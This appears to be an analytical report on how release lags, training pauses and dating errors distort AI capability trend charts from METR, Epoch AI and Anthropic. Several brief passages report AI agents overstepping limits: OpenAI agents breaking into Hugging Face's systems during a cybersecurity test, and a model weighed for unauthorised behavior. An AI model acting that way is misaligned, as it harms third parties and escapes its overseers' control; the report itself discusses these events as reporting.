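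The minimum can also be far below the real age. The UK government's AI Security Institute began testing Opus 4.5 on 13 November, but the model's label suggests that Anthropic had finished it on 1 November. If so, the testing window covered only about half of the lag.

At OpenAI, testing windows fell from months for GPT-4 and GPT-4o to between one and four weeks for later models. That fits Buck's account, but a company could also shorten the window by giving testers the model later, without changing its lag. There are signs that testers were short of time. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

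Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Among the models released since 2025, only GPT-5 had an evaluation window that long. If developers followed the code and finished a model before handing it over for evaluation, their release lags could not fall much below a month, so further shrinking could exaggerate the pace of progress only slightly.

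By these dates, a shorter release lag can explain only part of Opus 4.6's lead over the trend. On a trend through Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 was 2.6 months ahead on time horizons, using a four-month doubling time, and about 1.8 months ahead on the ECI. If Opus 4.5 had a lag of 23 days, cutting the lag to zero would have gained Opus 4.6 less than 0.8 months. That could explain at most about 30% of the time-horizon lead and about 40% of the ECI lead. It could explain more than half of the lead at METR's faster rate since 2024, but that lead was only 1.2 months. These estimates assume that Anthropic's labels mark the end of training and that the end of post-training is the right date to use. If most of the ability came from pretraining, the relevant lag would start at the end of pretraining, and it could have shrunk by more.

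The lag between the end of training and release fell from at most seven months for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 23 days for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The two models came out 32 months apart but finished training up to about 38 months apart, so release dates make progress between them look at most about 19% faster than it was. Dating models by end of training would lengthen METR's doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to at most about 156. The true correction is probably smaller, because OpenAI kept working on GPT-4 after August 2022 and the weights it released were less than seven months old.

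### Training pauses and release holds in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to delay models on purpose. News reports use "delay" for both pauses in training and holds on release, and the two affect a chart of capability trends differently.

If a developer pauses training, the model's end-of-training and release dates both move later, and a chart using either date shows a real slowdown. If a developer finishes a model and then holds it back, only the release date moves, so a chart by release date shows a slowdown even though the company's ability to build models has not slowed.

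In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused certain frontier training, including some of GPT-6 Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its isolation and monitoring, before continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

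A separate problem arose on 6 August, when OpenAI concluded after a few days of evaluating Astra that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet tighter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over the previous several weeks.

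OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. But according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to follow "in the coming days". Strictly, then, the model's general release date would be a little after 3 September.

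Some version of Astra was therefore at least four weeks old at release. That is about as long as METR's window for GPT-5, so the extra safety work did not obviously make Astra's lag unusual. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes an original release date, and part of the delay was to training, so outsiders can't tell how many days the hold added. Even if it added all four weeks, the effect on a chart would be small. At 14 points a year, 27 days of progress is about one point on the ECI, and at a four-month doubling time, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.17 over the same period.

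Cybersecurity scores raise a bigger problem. OpenAI notes that its published results on building cyberattacks reflect the access Astra's users get through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive work, rather than the default version. A chart that plotted those results at 3 September would date the ability to a day when the public could not use it.

OpenAI held its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, back for longer, saying on 28 September that it would not release it in October as planned. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behavior. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the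 Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. On 18 November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI still spoke of a delay and said that its developers had needed more time to make the model meet its safety standards. If OpenAI does release the model, it will appear on release-date charts with a lag of at least several weeks. Otherwise it won't appear on them.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if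 it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The delay postpones the end of training, so it should slow the trend whichever date is used.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause lengthens the lag of any model that Anthropic has already finished. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. This wait doesn't directly affect release dates, but it means that a new Anthropic model can't begin to speed up the company's AI research until at least 14 days after the end of training. A fixed wait lowers the trend once and doesn't change its slope.

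Outsiders can do little to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It gives one reason to believe the company, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement, so the hold has not stopped the company's recent releases.

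According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a lead of several months. This four-month hold is the company's longest known, much longer than the 23 days for Opus 4.5, and is the best evidence that lags for the strongest models have grown.

### Whether lags are shrinking, growing or diverging

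The evidence points to shorter lags at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, and to longer ones for some of the strongest models at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. There is less evidence for other developers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that mixes reporting with social media posts, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Google was releasing models frequently while its rivals held some of theirs back. But frequent releases don't imply short lags, since a company could release a model every week and still have finished each one six months earlier.

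Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, sometimes release in stages too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot announced the model and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then released the weights 11 days later. The paper recommends that release records include four dates for each model: its announcement, the first hosted access, the release of the weights, and the day a given kind of user could actually run it. Recording these dates would resolve many of the disagreements between databases, but it would not reveal the release lag, because none of them is the end of training.

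No one appears to have estimated release lags systematically. The largest set of release data in this report, from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Because it deals with models that reached the EU and UK late or never, it can show that "general release" has different dates in different places, but not how long a developer had a model before anyone else did.

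Lags are probably diverging between developers, but the evidence that they are growing comes from a handful of models at two companies. Buck expected lags to grow again for a different reason. He argued that if one company pulled well ahead, perhaps because its own AI was speeding up its research, it would feel less pressure to release its models. The 2026 holds don't fit that prediction well. Both companies gave safety as the reason, and Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

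Some researchers expect more secrecy. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, says the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. Without scores for those models, outsiders cannot convert that gap into a number of months.

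If lags keep growing, charts by release date will understate how fast developers are improving their models. Epoch AI measured 14 points a year by release date. If the lag at the frontier grew from one month to three over a year of progress at that rate, the pace by end of training would be 16.8 points a year.

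## Random dating errors, record-setting models and the 2024 acceleration

If all developers' release lags shrink together, progress looks faster than it is. But most dating errors are less systematic. A company may hold one model for three weeks and the next for three months, or a database may list one model's preview date and another's launch date. These errors move models left and right on the chart more or less at random, and they make a fitted line too flat rather than cancelling out.

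### How scattered dates flatten a trend

Suppose a model whose true date is *t* scores *a* + *b*·*t*, and the chart places it at *x* = *t* + *e*. The error *e* varies from model to model with a standard deviation of σ and has nothing to do with *t*. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of the scores with the plotted dates, divided by the variance of the plotted dates. The errors don't change the covariance on average, because they are unrelated to the scores, but they spread the dates out and so add σ² to the variance. The slope on the chart is therefore about

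*b* × Var(*t*) / (Var(*t*) + σ²).

Random dating errors flatten the fitted trend line, an effect statisticians call attenuation. This happens because some models are at the right-hand edge of the chart only because their dates are too late, and they score below the true line. Some at the left-hand edge have dates that are too early, and they score above it.

A constant dating error leaves the slope unchanged, so only the scatter in the errors flattens it. For models spread evenly over *W* months, the variance of the true dates is *W*²/12, so the flattening grows quickly as the window gets shorter.

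| Window | Slope kept if dates scatter by 1 month | By 2 months | By 3 months | With 2 months of scatter, a 4-month doubling time looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 4.0 months |
| 2 years | 98% | 92% | 84% | 4.3 months |
| 1 year | 92% | 75% | 57% | 5.3 months |
| 6 months | 75% | 43% | 25% | 9.3 months |

Random dating errors are therefore harmless for METR's trend since 2019 but serious for any claim about the past year. On average, they hide accelerations. If horizons had doubled every four months for six years and the dates scattered by two months, a fit to the last year alone would give a doubling time of 5.3 months, which would look like a slowdown. METR's trend since 2024 covers about 21 months of releases, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5. With the same scatter, its doubling time of 89 days is about a tenth too long, and the true figure is nearer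 80 days.

Besides this average effect, a two-month scatter in the dates of five models in a one-year window would make the fitted slope vary by roughly a quarter in either direction, even if every score were measured without error. An analyst could easily see an acceleration that came only from random dating errors.

A scatter of two months is probably too pessimistic for recent models. The seven known periods of outside testing before release, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, have a standard deviation of about three weeks, mostly because of GPT-4o. These periods are shorter than the full lags, so the lags could vary more. If three weeks is right, a one-year fit recovers about 96% of the true slope. The long holds of 2026 will have increased the scatter again.

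### Dating errors beside testing errors

METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval is 2.1 doublings wide, or 8.4 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. The testing error for this model therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 months, about the same size as a two-month dating error. On METR's older tasks, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the testing error was nearly twice as large. METR has reduced the testing error by adding long tasks, but the dating error has not fallen by a comparable amount.

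An error in a model's horizon moves its point up or down, which adds noise but doesn't tilt the trend line on average, while an error in its date moves the point sideways and does tilt the line. The two errors are independent because estimating the horizons doesn't involve release dates.

METR's intervals also overstate the uncertainty in comparing two models. They reflect how much the results might change with a different set of tasks, but METR gives every model largely the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, most models' time horizons will be overestimated together. Dating errors are more specific to each model, so they probably account for a larger share of the uncertainty in the gap between two models than the intervals suggest.

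In the March 2026 analysis that corrected its horizons, METR listed what it considered the main sources of uncertainty. The list omits release dates, which is reasonable for an article about the horizons themselves. Each item can be converted into months to compare it with a dating error.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Equivalent at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
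| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | 4 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 2.5 months |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, 5–10% either way for most others | 2.9 months for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in the human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models | 2.1 months |
| For comparison, a date two months wrong | 29% lower or 41% higher relative to the trend | 2 months |

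METR's method for handling noise in human completion times would also work for dates. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. To measure the effect of this noise on the horizons, METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added more noise of the same kind to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate what they would have been with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this cut the horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against putting much weight on the exact number.

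Suppose the same procedure is applied to a one-year trend with a two-month scatter in the dates. The fitted slope starts at 75% of the true one. Adding the same amount of noise again lowers it to 60%, and adding that amount once more lowers it to 50%. Extrapolating one step back, to dates with no noise, should recover 100%. A straight line through the first two values gives only 90%, and the exponential curve that METR used for its horizons gives 94%, so the answer depends on the curve. The method also needs a value for σ, which outsiders can only guess while developers keep their training dates private.

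Kwa and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis on METR's original forecast, which extended the trend to the date when a model would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours). They ran 10,000 random variations for each of several sources of error. In some they resampled the tasks, attempts or models. In others they varied the weighting and other settings of the fit, or multiplied each human completion time by a random factor. The 80% confidence interval for the forecast was mid-2028 to mid-2030. They did not vary the release dates.

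A two-month scatter in model dates changes the slope of the trend since 2019 by only 1%. It matters more for the alternative forecast by Kwa and colleagues, which used only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 and reached one-month horizons as early as late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in that trend because it contained only seven frontier models. Those models came out over roughly a year, so a two-month scatter would also have flattened the slope by about a quarter.

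An error in the slope can throw a forecast off by years. Kwa and colleagues calculate that at a doubling time of 218 days, going from o1's 39-minute horizon to a one-month horizon would take 4.8 years. If every horizon were half as long as measured, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later, and if the slope were a quarter flatter, 1.6 years later.

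Other forecasters treat dates the same way. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, fits METR's horizons against release dates and resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range for when horizons will reach a working day, week, month or year. Each resampled model keeps its date. Resampling captures some of the effect of dating errors, because misdated models lie further from the line and widen the range. But every resample contains the same kind of errors, which flatten the fitted line on average, so the range is centred on a slope that is too low.

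### How date order picks the frontier

Most trend lines use only frontier models, so a wrong date can also change which models are in the fit. Dating a strong model too early removes every weaker record-setting model between the wrong date and the right one. A model dated too late can itself drop out if a stronger one came out before the assigned date.

Epoch AI's copy of METR's results is a real example. METR uses GPT-2's announcement date and plots its stand-in for GPT-3.5 at GPT-3.5's date. Epoch dates GPT-2 to 5 November 2019 and the stand-in to 18 September 2023, six months after GPT-4. The stand-in is therefore a frontier model on METR's chart but not on one that uses Epoch's dates.

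A line fitted to the same horizons for frontier models released before 2024 gives a doubling time of about 220 days with METR's dates and about 190 days with Epoch's. On the same set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The speed-up is therefore about 2.0 times with METR's dates and 1.8 times with Epoch's.

Errors in scores also affect which models count as record-setting. In Epoch's index, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's record by 0.77 points, but the intervals around the two scores are 13 and 18 points wide. The odds that Claude 3 Opus was ever really a frontier model are close to even. Many records in the index have margins this narrow, and a small change in a date or a score can add or remove several of them.

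### Epoch's 2024 breakpoint

The ECI is also the basis for one of the best-known claims that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI published its method and nearly all its data, so outsiders can check how much the result depends on how models are dated.

Epoch used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, relaxing its usual rules to accept models from before 2023 with as few as three benchmark scores. It went through the list in date order and kept 17 frontier models. Epoch then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It fitted both slopes for each of 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the breakpoint with the smallest squared errors.

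The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using the AIC and the BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Lower is better on both. The AIC was 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the bent one, which makes the bent line about 13.5 times as well supported. The BIC was 50.4 for the straight line and 47.0 for the bent one, a ratio of 5.7. However, the AIC tends to favour complicated models in small samples, and this one has only 17 points. The usual correction lowers the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 4.

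Epoch also resampled its data many times with replacement, a procedure called a bootstrap, and refitted the lines each time.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope before the breakpoint | 8.3 points a year | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the breakpoint | 15.5 points a year | 13 | 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

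The bent line beat the straight one on the AIC in 90% of the resamples and on the BIC in about 80%. Some models appear twice in a resample and others not at all, so the frontier varies between resamples. Each model keeps its date, as in the forecasts above, so the ranges allow for a different selection of models but not a different rule for dating them.

The line before the breakpoint relies on only six of the 17 frontier models. Four of those date from December 2021 to March 2022, a span of just over three months, and the other two are GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch advises caution about the scores from before 2023, some of which have very wide intervals.

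Three of the first four models (DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG) were never released, so the early part of the frontier is dated mostly by announcement and the rest mostly by release.

### Re-dating the frontier

Applying Epoch's method to its published table reproduces its reported slopes to within 0.01 points a year, so the same method can be used to test other dates. Only the first row below is Epoch's own fit. The other fits use Epoch's scores and hold the breakpoint at 8 April 2024 so that the rows are comparable.

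| Change to Epoch's data | Frontier models | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4 dated to 31 August 2022 | 17 | 7.9 | 15.5 | 1.97 |
| Unreleased models left out | 15 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro dated to 15 February 2024 | 14 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's score treated as a September 2024 result | 17 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 1.99 |

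Moving GPT-4 back to August 2022, when OpenAI probably finished pretraining it, makes the early rise steeper and the plateau after it longer. The slope before the break falls and the acceleration grows. The slope of a simple line through the first seven frontier models also falls, from 8.2 points a year to 7.7. However, the evidence for a bend gets somewhat weaker because GPT-4 now lies further from either line, and the bent line's AIC advantage shrinks from 5.2 to 3.5.

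This change moves one model and keeps the rest at their release dates, which is fair only if the other lags were short. If every other frontier model had a lag of about a month, the right correction for GPT-4 would be closer to six months than seven, and the ratio would still rise, but by a little less.

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024 and gave a limited group of developers access to it, but Epoch's table dates the model to 24 May. Moving the date back 99 days puts the model before Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all of which scored lower. Those three models then no longer set records, and the frontier loses the low, flat stretch that made progress before April 2024 look slow.

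With the February date, the acceleration almost vanishes. The two slopes are 10.6 and 11.6 points a year, a ratio of 1.09, and a single straight line fits nearly as well as a bent one. Fitting the models on either side of the break separately gives slopes of 11.4 and 13.5, a ratio of 1.2. The best-fitting breakpoint also moves from 2024 to early 2022, around GPT-3.5, and the bend there is a slowdown. Epoch's bootstrap range for the slope ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, so changing a single disputed date can move the result outside the range estimated by resampling.

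The February date probably doesn't belong with the score, though it would be a serious problem for Epoch's claim if it did. Google kept updating Gemini 1.5 Pro under the same name. In its September 2026 table, Epoch AI splits the model into a May 2024 version, which scored 127.17, and a September 2024 version, which scored 132.69. The older table has a single entry, which scored 132.32. Most of that score seems to have come from the September version, so the older table dated it about four months too early, and a February date would make the error larger.

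Dating the score to September removes Gemini 1.5 Pro from the frontier, because o1-mini had already beaten it on 12 September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, becomes a frontier model in its place. The slope ratio is then about 2.0, slightly higher than Epoch reported.

The February date can be tested more cleanly on the newer table's line for non-reasoning models, which rises 6.4 points a year. Dating the May version's score of 127.17 to February removes only Claude 3 Opus from that line and lowers the slope to 6.3. The February version may have been weaker than the May one, and if so, even this small change overstates the effect.

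GPT-4's date matters more in the newer analysis, however, because that analysis leaves out everything from before 2023. GPT-4 is now the first model on its line, more than 11 months before the next. Moving it to August 2022 cuts the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 points a year to 4.7 and raises the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope from 2.2 to 3.0. A chart by release date may therefore understate the 2024 acceleration, but one model's date is a poor basis for estimating by how much.

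Random errors in the dates would have the same effect. If the dates on both sides of the April 2024 break are off by two months at random, the line after the break loses more of its slope than the line before it, because the later line covers a shorter period. A true ratio of just under 2.0 would then appear as 1.85.

### How much a shrinking lag could explain

Only systematic errors could produce a false acceleration, and the main candidate is a shrinking release lag. Epoch's faster period lasts 20 months, from April 2024 to December 2025. By the limit (*k* − 1) × *W*, the lag would have had to shrink by 0.85 × 20, or 17 months, to create a slope ratio of 1.85 in that time.

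Developers would therefore have had to finish the frontier models of April 2024 by November 2022, four months before the public got GPT-4. No developer shows any sign of having done so. A least-squares line can exaggerate the effect of a sudden cut in the lag by up to half, but even in that worst case the lag would have had to fall by more than 11 months.

More realistic lags explain much less of the acceleration. If the lag fell over the 20 months from seven months, the most that GPT-4's could have been, to one month, progress would look 1.3 times as fast as it was, leaving a real acceleration of about 1.4. If it fell from the ten weeks for which outsiders had some version of GPT-4o to the 23 days suggested by Claude Opus 4.5's label, progress would look only 1.08 times as fast as it was, and the real acceleration would be about 1.7.

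A slope ratio of 1.3, the lower end of Epoch's range, requires lags to fall by only six months. If the true ratio is near 1.3, shorter lags could therefore explain the whole acceleration, but only if lags in early 2024 were as long as the longest estimate for GPT-4.

The corresponding claim for METR's horizons is also weaker than the one for the ECI. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's data from October 2024. If the lag fell by 5.6 months over the 14 months to December 2025, that would be enough to produce the acceleration. Anthropic's lag may have been that long for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if Amodei's remark about the model's training referred to that version. But the other developers would have needed similar lags, and OpenAI, at least, seems to have shortened its lags before October 2024.

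Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) revisited the question with more data. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It prepared the data for each measure in four ways. One used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set records, so the order of dates did not affect which models counted as frontier. Another filled in daily values between records, so that a period with many releases would not look like fast progress just because it had more points. Epoch also checked whether dropping any one model, or any tenth of the daily data, changed which curve did best.

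Progress sped up on three of the measures, and separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later scores best. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep and included a one-time jump. These results held for all four ways of preparing the data, but Epoch does not describe any test that changed the dates. The three measures cover many of the same models, and a wrong date shifts a model on every measure that includes it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

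On the fourth measure, WeirdML, scores rose in a single straight line. Shorter lags would have made progress look faster there too, since the same companies released the models, so the lags can't be the whole reason for the speed-up on the other three measures. Epoch attributes the steady trend to WeirdML's rules, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But WeirdML covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a modest acceleration could go unnoticed.

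Dating has more influence on the estimated start of the acceleration. Epoch's range for the breakpoint is 17 months wide. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* also found an uncertain breakpoint when it fitted a bent line to METR's frontier models, then repeated the fit thousands of times with a fifth of the models left out. The middle half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but the 5th percentile was the start of 2023. One commenter with long experience of such fits had predicted that the breakpoint would be unstable.

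The post's leading candidate for the cause of the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, but it notes a problem with the timing. The faster trend seems to start in early 2024, while OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September. This gap is measured by release dates. OpenAI appears to have had the method behind o1 by late 2023, so a chart by end of training could put the first reasoning models closer to the start of the faster trend. That would not fully solve the problem, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are also on the faster trend and are not reasoning models. Because the breakpoints are so uncertain and the lags between training and release are unknown, release dates can support a claim that progress sped up around 2024, but not a claim about which model or method started it.

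## Comparing a held-back model with released ones: Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch's 2024 acceleration holds under most changes of date because it runs over 20 months, and a plausible dating error is small compared with that. The acceleration that Anthropic measured in spring 2026 depends on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced only 61 days after releasing its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Over such a short period, a few weeks' difference in the date matters a great deal, and Mythos Preview has no general release date.

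### From first internal use to a public model

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Because of worrying early signs in training, it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, which it had not done with earlier models. On 7 April it announced the model and gave access to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. It withheld the model from everyone else, largely because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own.

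The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March. METR added the result to its tracker on 8 May. The public first got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners.

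| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Opus 4.6's release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 19 |
| March | METR tests an early version | 24 to 54 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives partners access | 61 |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| 8 May | METR adds Mythos Preview (early) to its tracker | 92 |
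| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 124 |

The list lacks the end of training for the version that partners received. Anthropic ran the tests in its system card on the final snapshot of the model unless it noted otherwise, so it must have finished those weights between 24 February and 7 April, early enough to leave time for the tests. The 9 June date belongs to a newer model. It is the right date for when the public could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but not for when Anthropic had one.

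### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, with Claude Mythos Preview. Like the original, the AECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is on the same scale. It can place a model that lacks scores on some benchmarks, but the error range is wider when there are few results. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. The two sets have few benchmarks and models in common, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

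To look for acceleration, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and selected the frontier models among them. It then fitted a two-piece line with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the breakpoint was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on the model chosen. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for both ends of that range. The lowest ratio comes from a break at Opus 4.5, where the slope rises from 15.5 AECI points a year to 28.8, and the highest from a break at Opus 4.6, where it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

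The larger ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only model after the break. Its score is also the least certain on the chart, because most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure it well. Anthropic's error bars come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and it called the ones for Mythos Preview "quite large". It also described refitting the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at first, but it gave no result. Neither test varied the models' dates, and neither did Epoch's resampling of the ECI.

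Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upward and that its own AI was not the cause. Its staff attributed the gains to human research done without much help from the models of the time. Anthropic also noted that the slope up to Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have sped up its own development. This argument relies on the date internal use began, 24 February, because any contribution from Mythos Preview started no earlier than that and would show up only in later models.

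### Which date the chart uses

Anthropic's description of the method doesn't state which date it plots, though the wording of the check on past models suggests release dates. Mythos Preview had no release in the ordinary sense, and the best clue to its date is in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as "released earlier" than Opus 4.7, which fits 7 April but not 9 June.

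The published slopes help to rule out the internal-use date. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the scores by eye from Anthropic's chart at about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is dated to its internal use on 24 February, that 8-point rise took 19 days, a pace of about 154 points a year and more than twice the 67.4 that Anthropic's fit implies.

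A rise of 8 points in the 61 days from Opus 4.6 to 7 April is 48 points a year, which is too low. At 67.4 points a year, the same rise would take about 43 days, which would date Mythos Preview to 20 March. The slope with the break at Opus 4.5 fits 7 April better. If Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both lay near the old line, Mythos Preview scored about 11 points more than Opus 4.5. That is 30 points a year if Mythos Preview is dated 7 April and 35 if it is dated 20 March, compared with Anthropic's figure of 28.8. The two slopes imply different dates, probably because readings by eye are rough or because the fitted line doesn't pass exactly through Opus 4.6. The axis therefore most likely uses release dates for the earlier models and the announcement date for Mythos Preview.

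The blogger's headline figure of eight months depends on the same discrepancy. The blogger multiplied the two months between the models by the slope ratio of 4.28 to get 8.6 months of ordinary progress. But the 8 points on the chart represent only about six months of progress at the old pace. Since two months had passed, Mythos Preview was roughly four months ahead.

### The 24-day doubling time

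A forum commenter posted a larger estimate the day Anthropic announced the model, using a method that converts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, into time horizons. The method uses the timestamps on programmers' saved changes to estimate how long the benchmark's tasks take people. It also assumes that success falls off with task length in the same way for every model, so each score corresponds to one time horizon. Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% became 6 hours, and Mythos Preview's 93.9% became 34.4 hours, 5.7 times as long.

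A second commenter divided the 61 days between the two models by the 2.5 doublings in that increase and got a doubling time of 24 days. METR's trend at the time had a doubling time of about four months.

Another commenter objected that this compared a release date with a preview date. Opus 4.6 had presumably existed as an internal preview before 5 February too, so the true gap was longer than 61 days. The principle is right and can be tested with numbers.

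| Assumption | Days between the models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 at release, Mythos Preview at announcement | 61 | 24 days |
| Opus 4.6 dated 23 days earlier, the likely lag of Opus 4.5 | 84 | 33 days |
| Opus 4.6 dated 42 days earlier, the time from Mythos Preview's first internal use to its announcement | 103 | 41 days |
| Opus 4.6 at release, Mythos Preview dated to Fable 5's release | 124 | 49 days |
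| Needed for a four-month doubling time | 307 | 122 days |

Accounting for the objection can roughly halve the estimated pace, but it can't return the pace to normal. For a normal pace, Anthropic would have needed to finish Opus 4.6 by early June 2025, more than five months before it released the weaker Opus 4.5.

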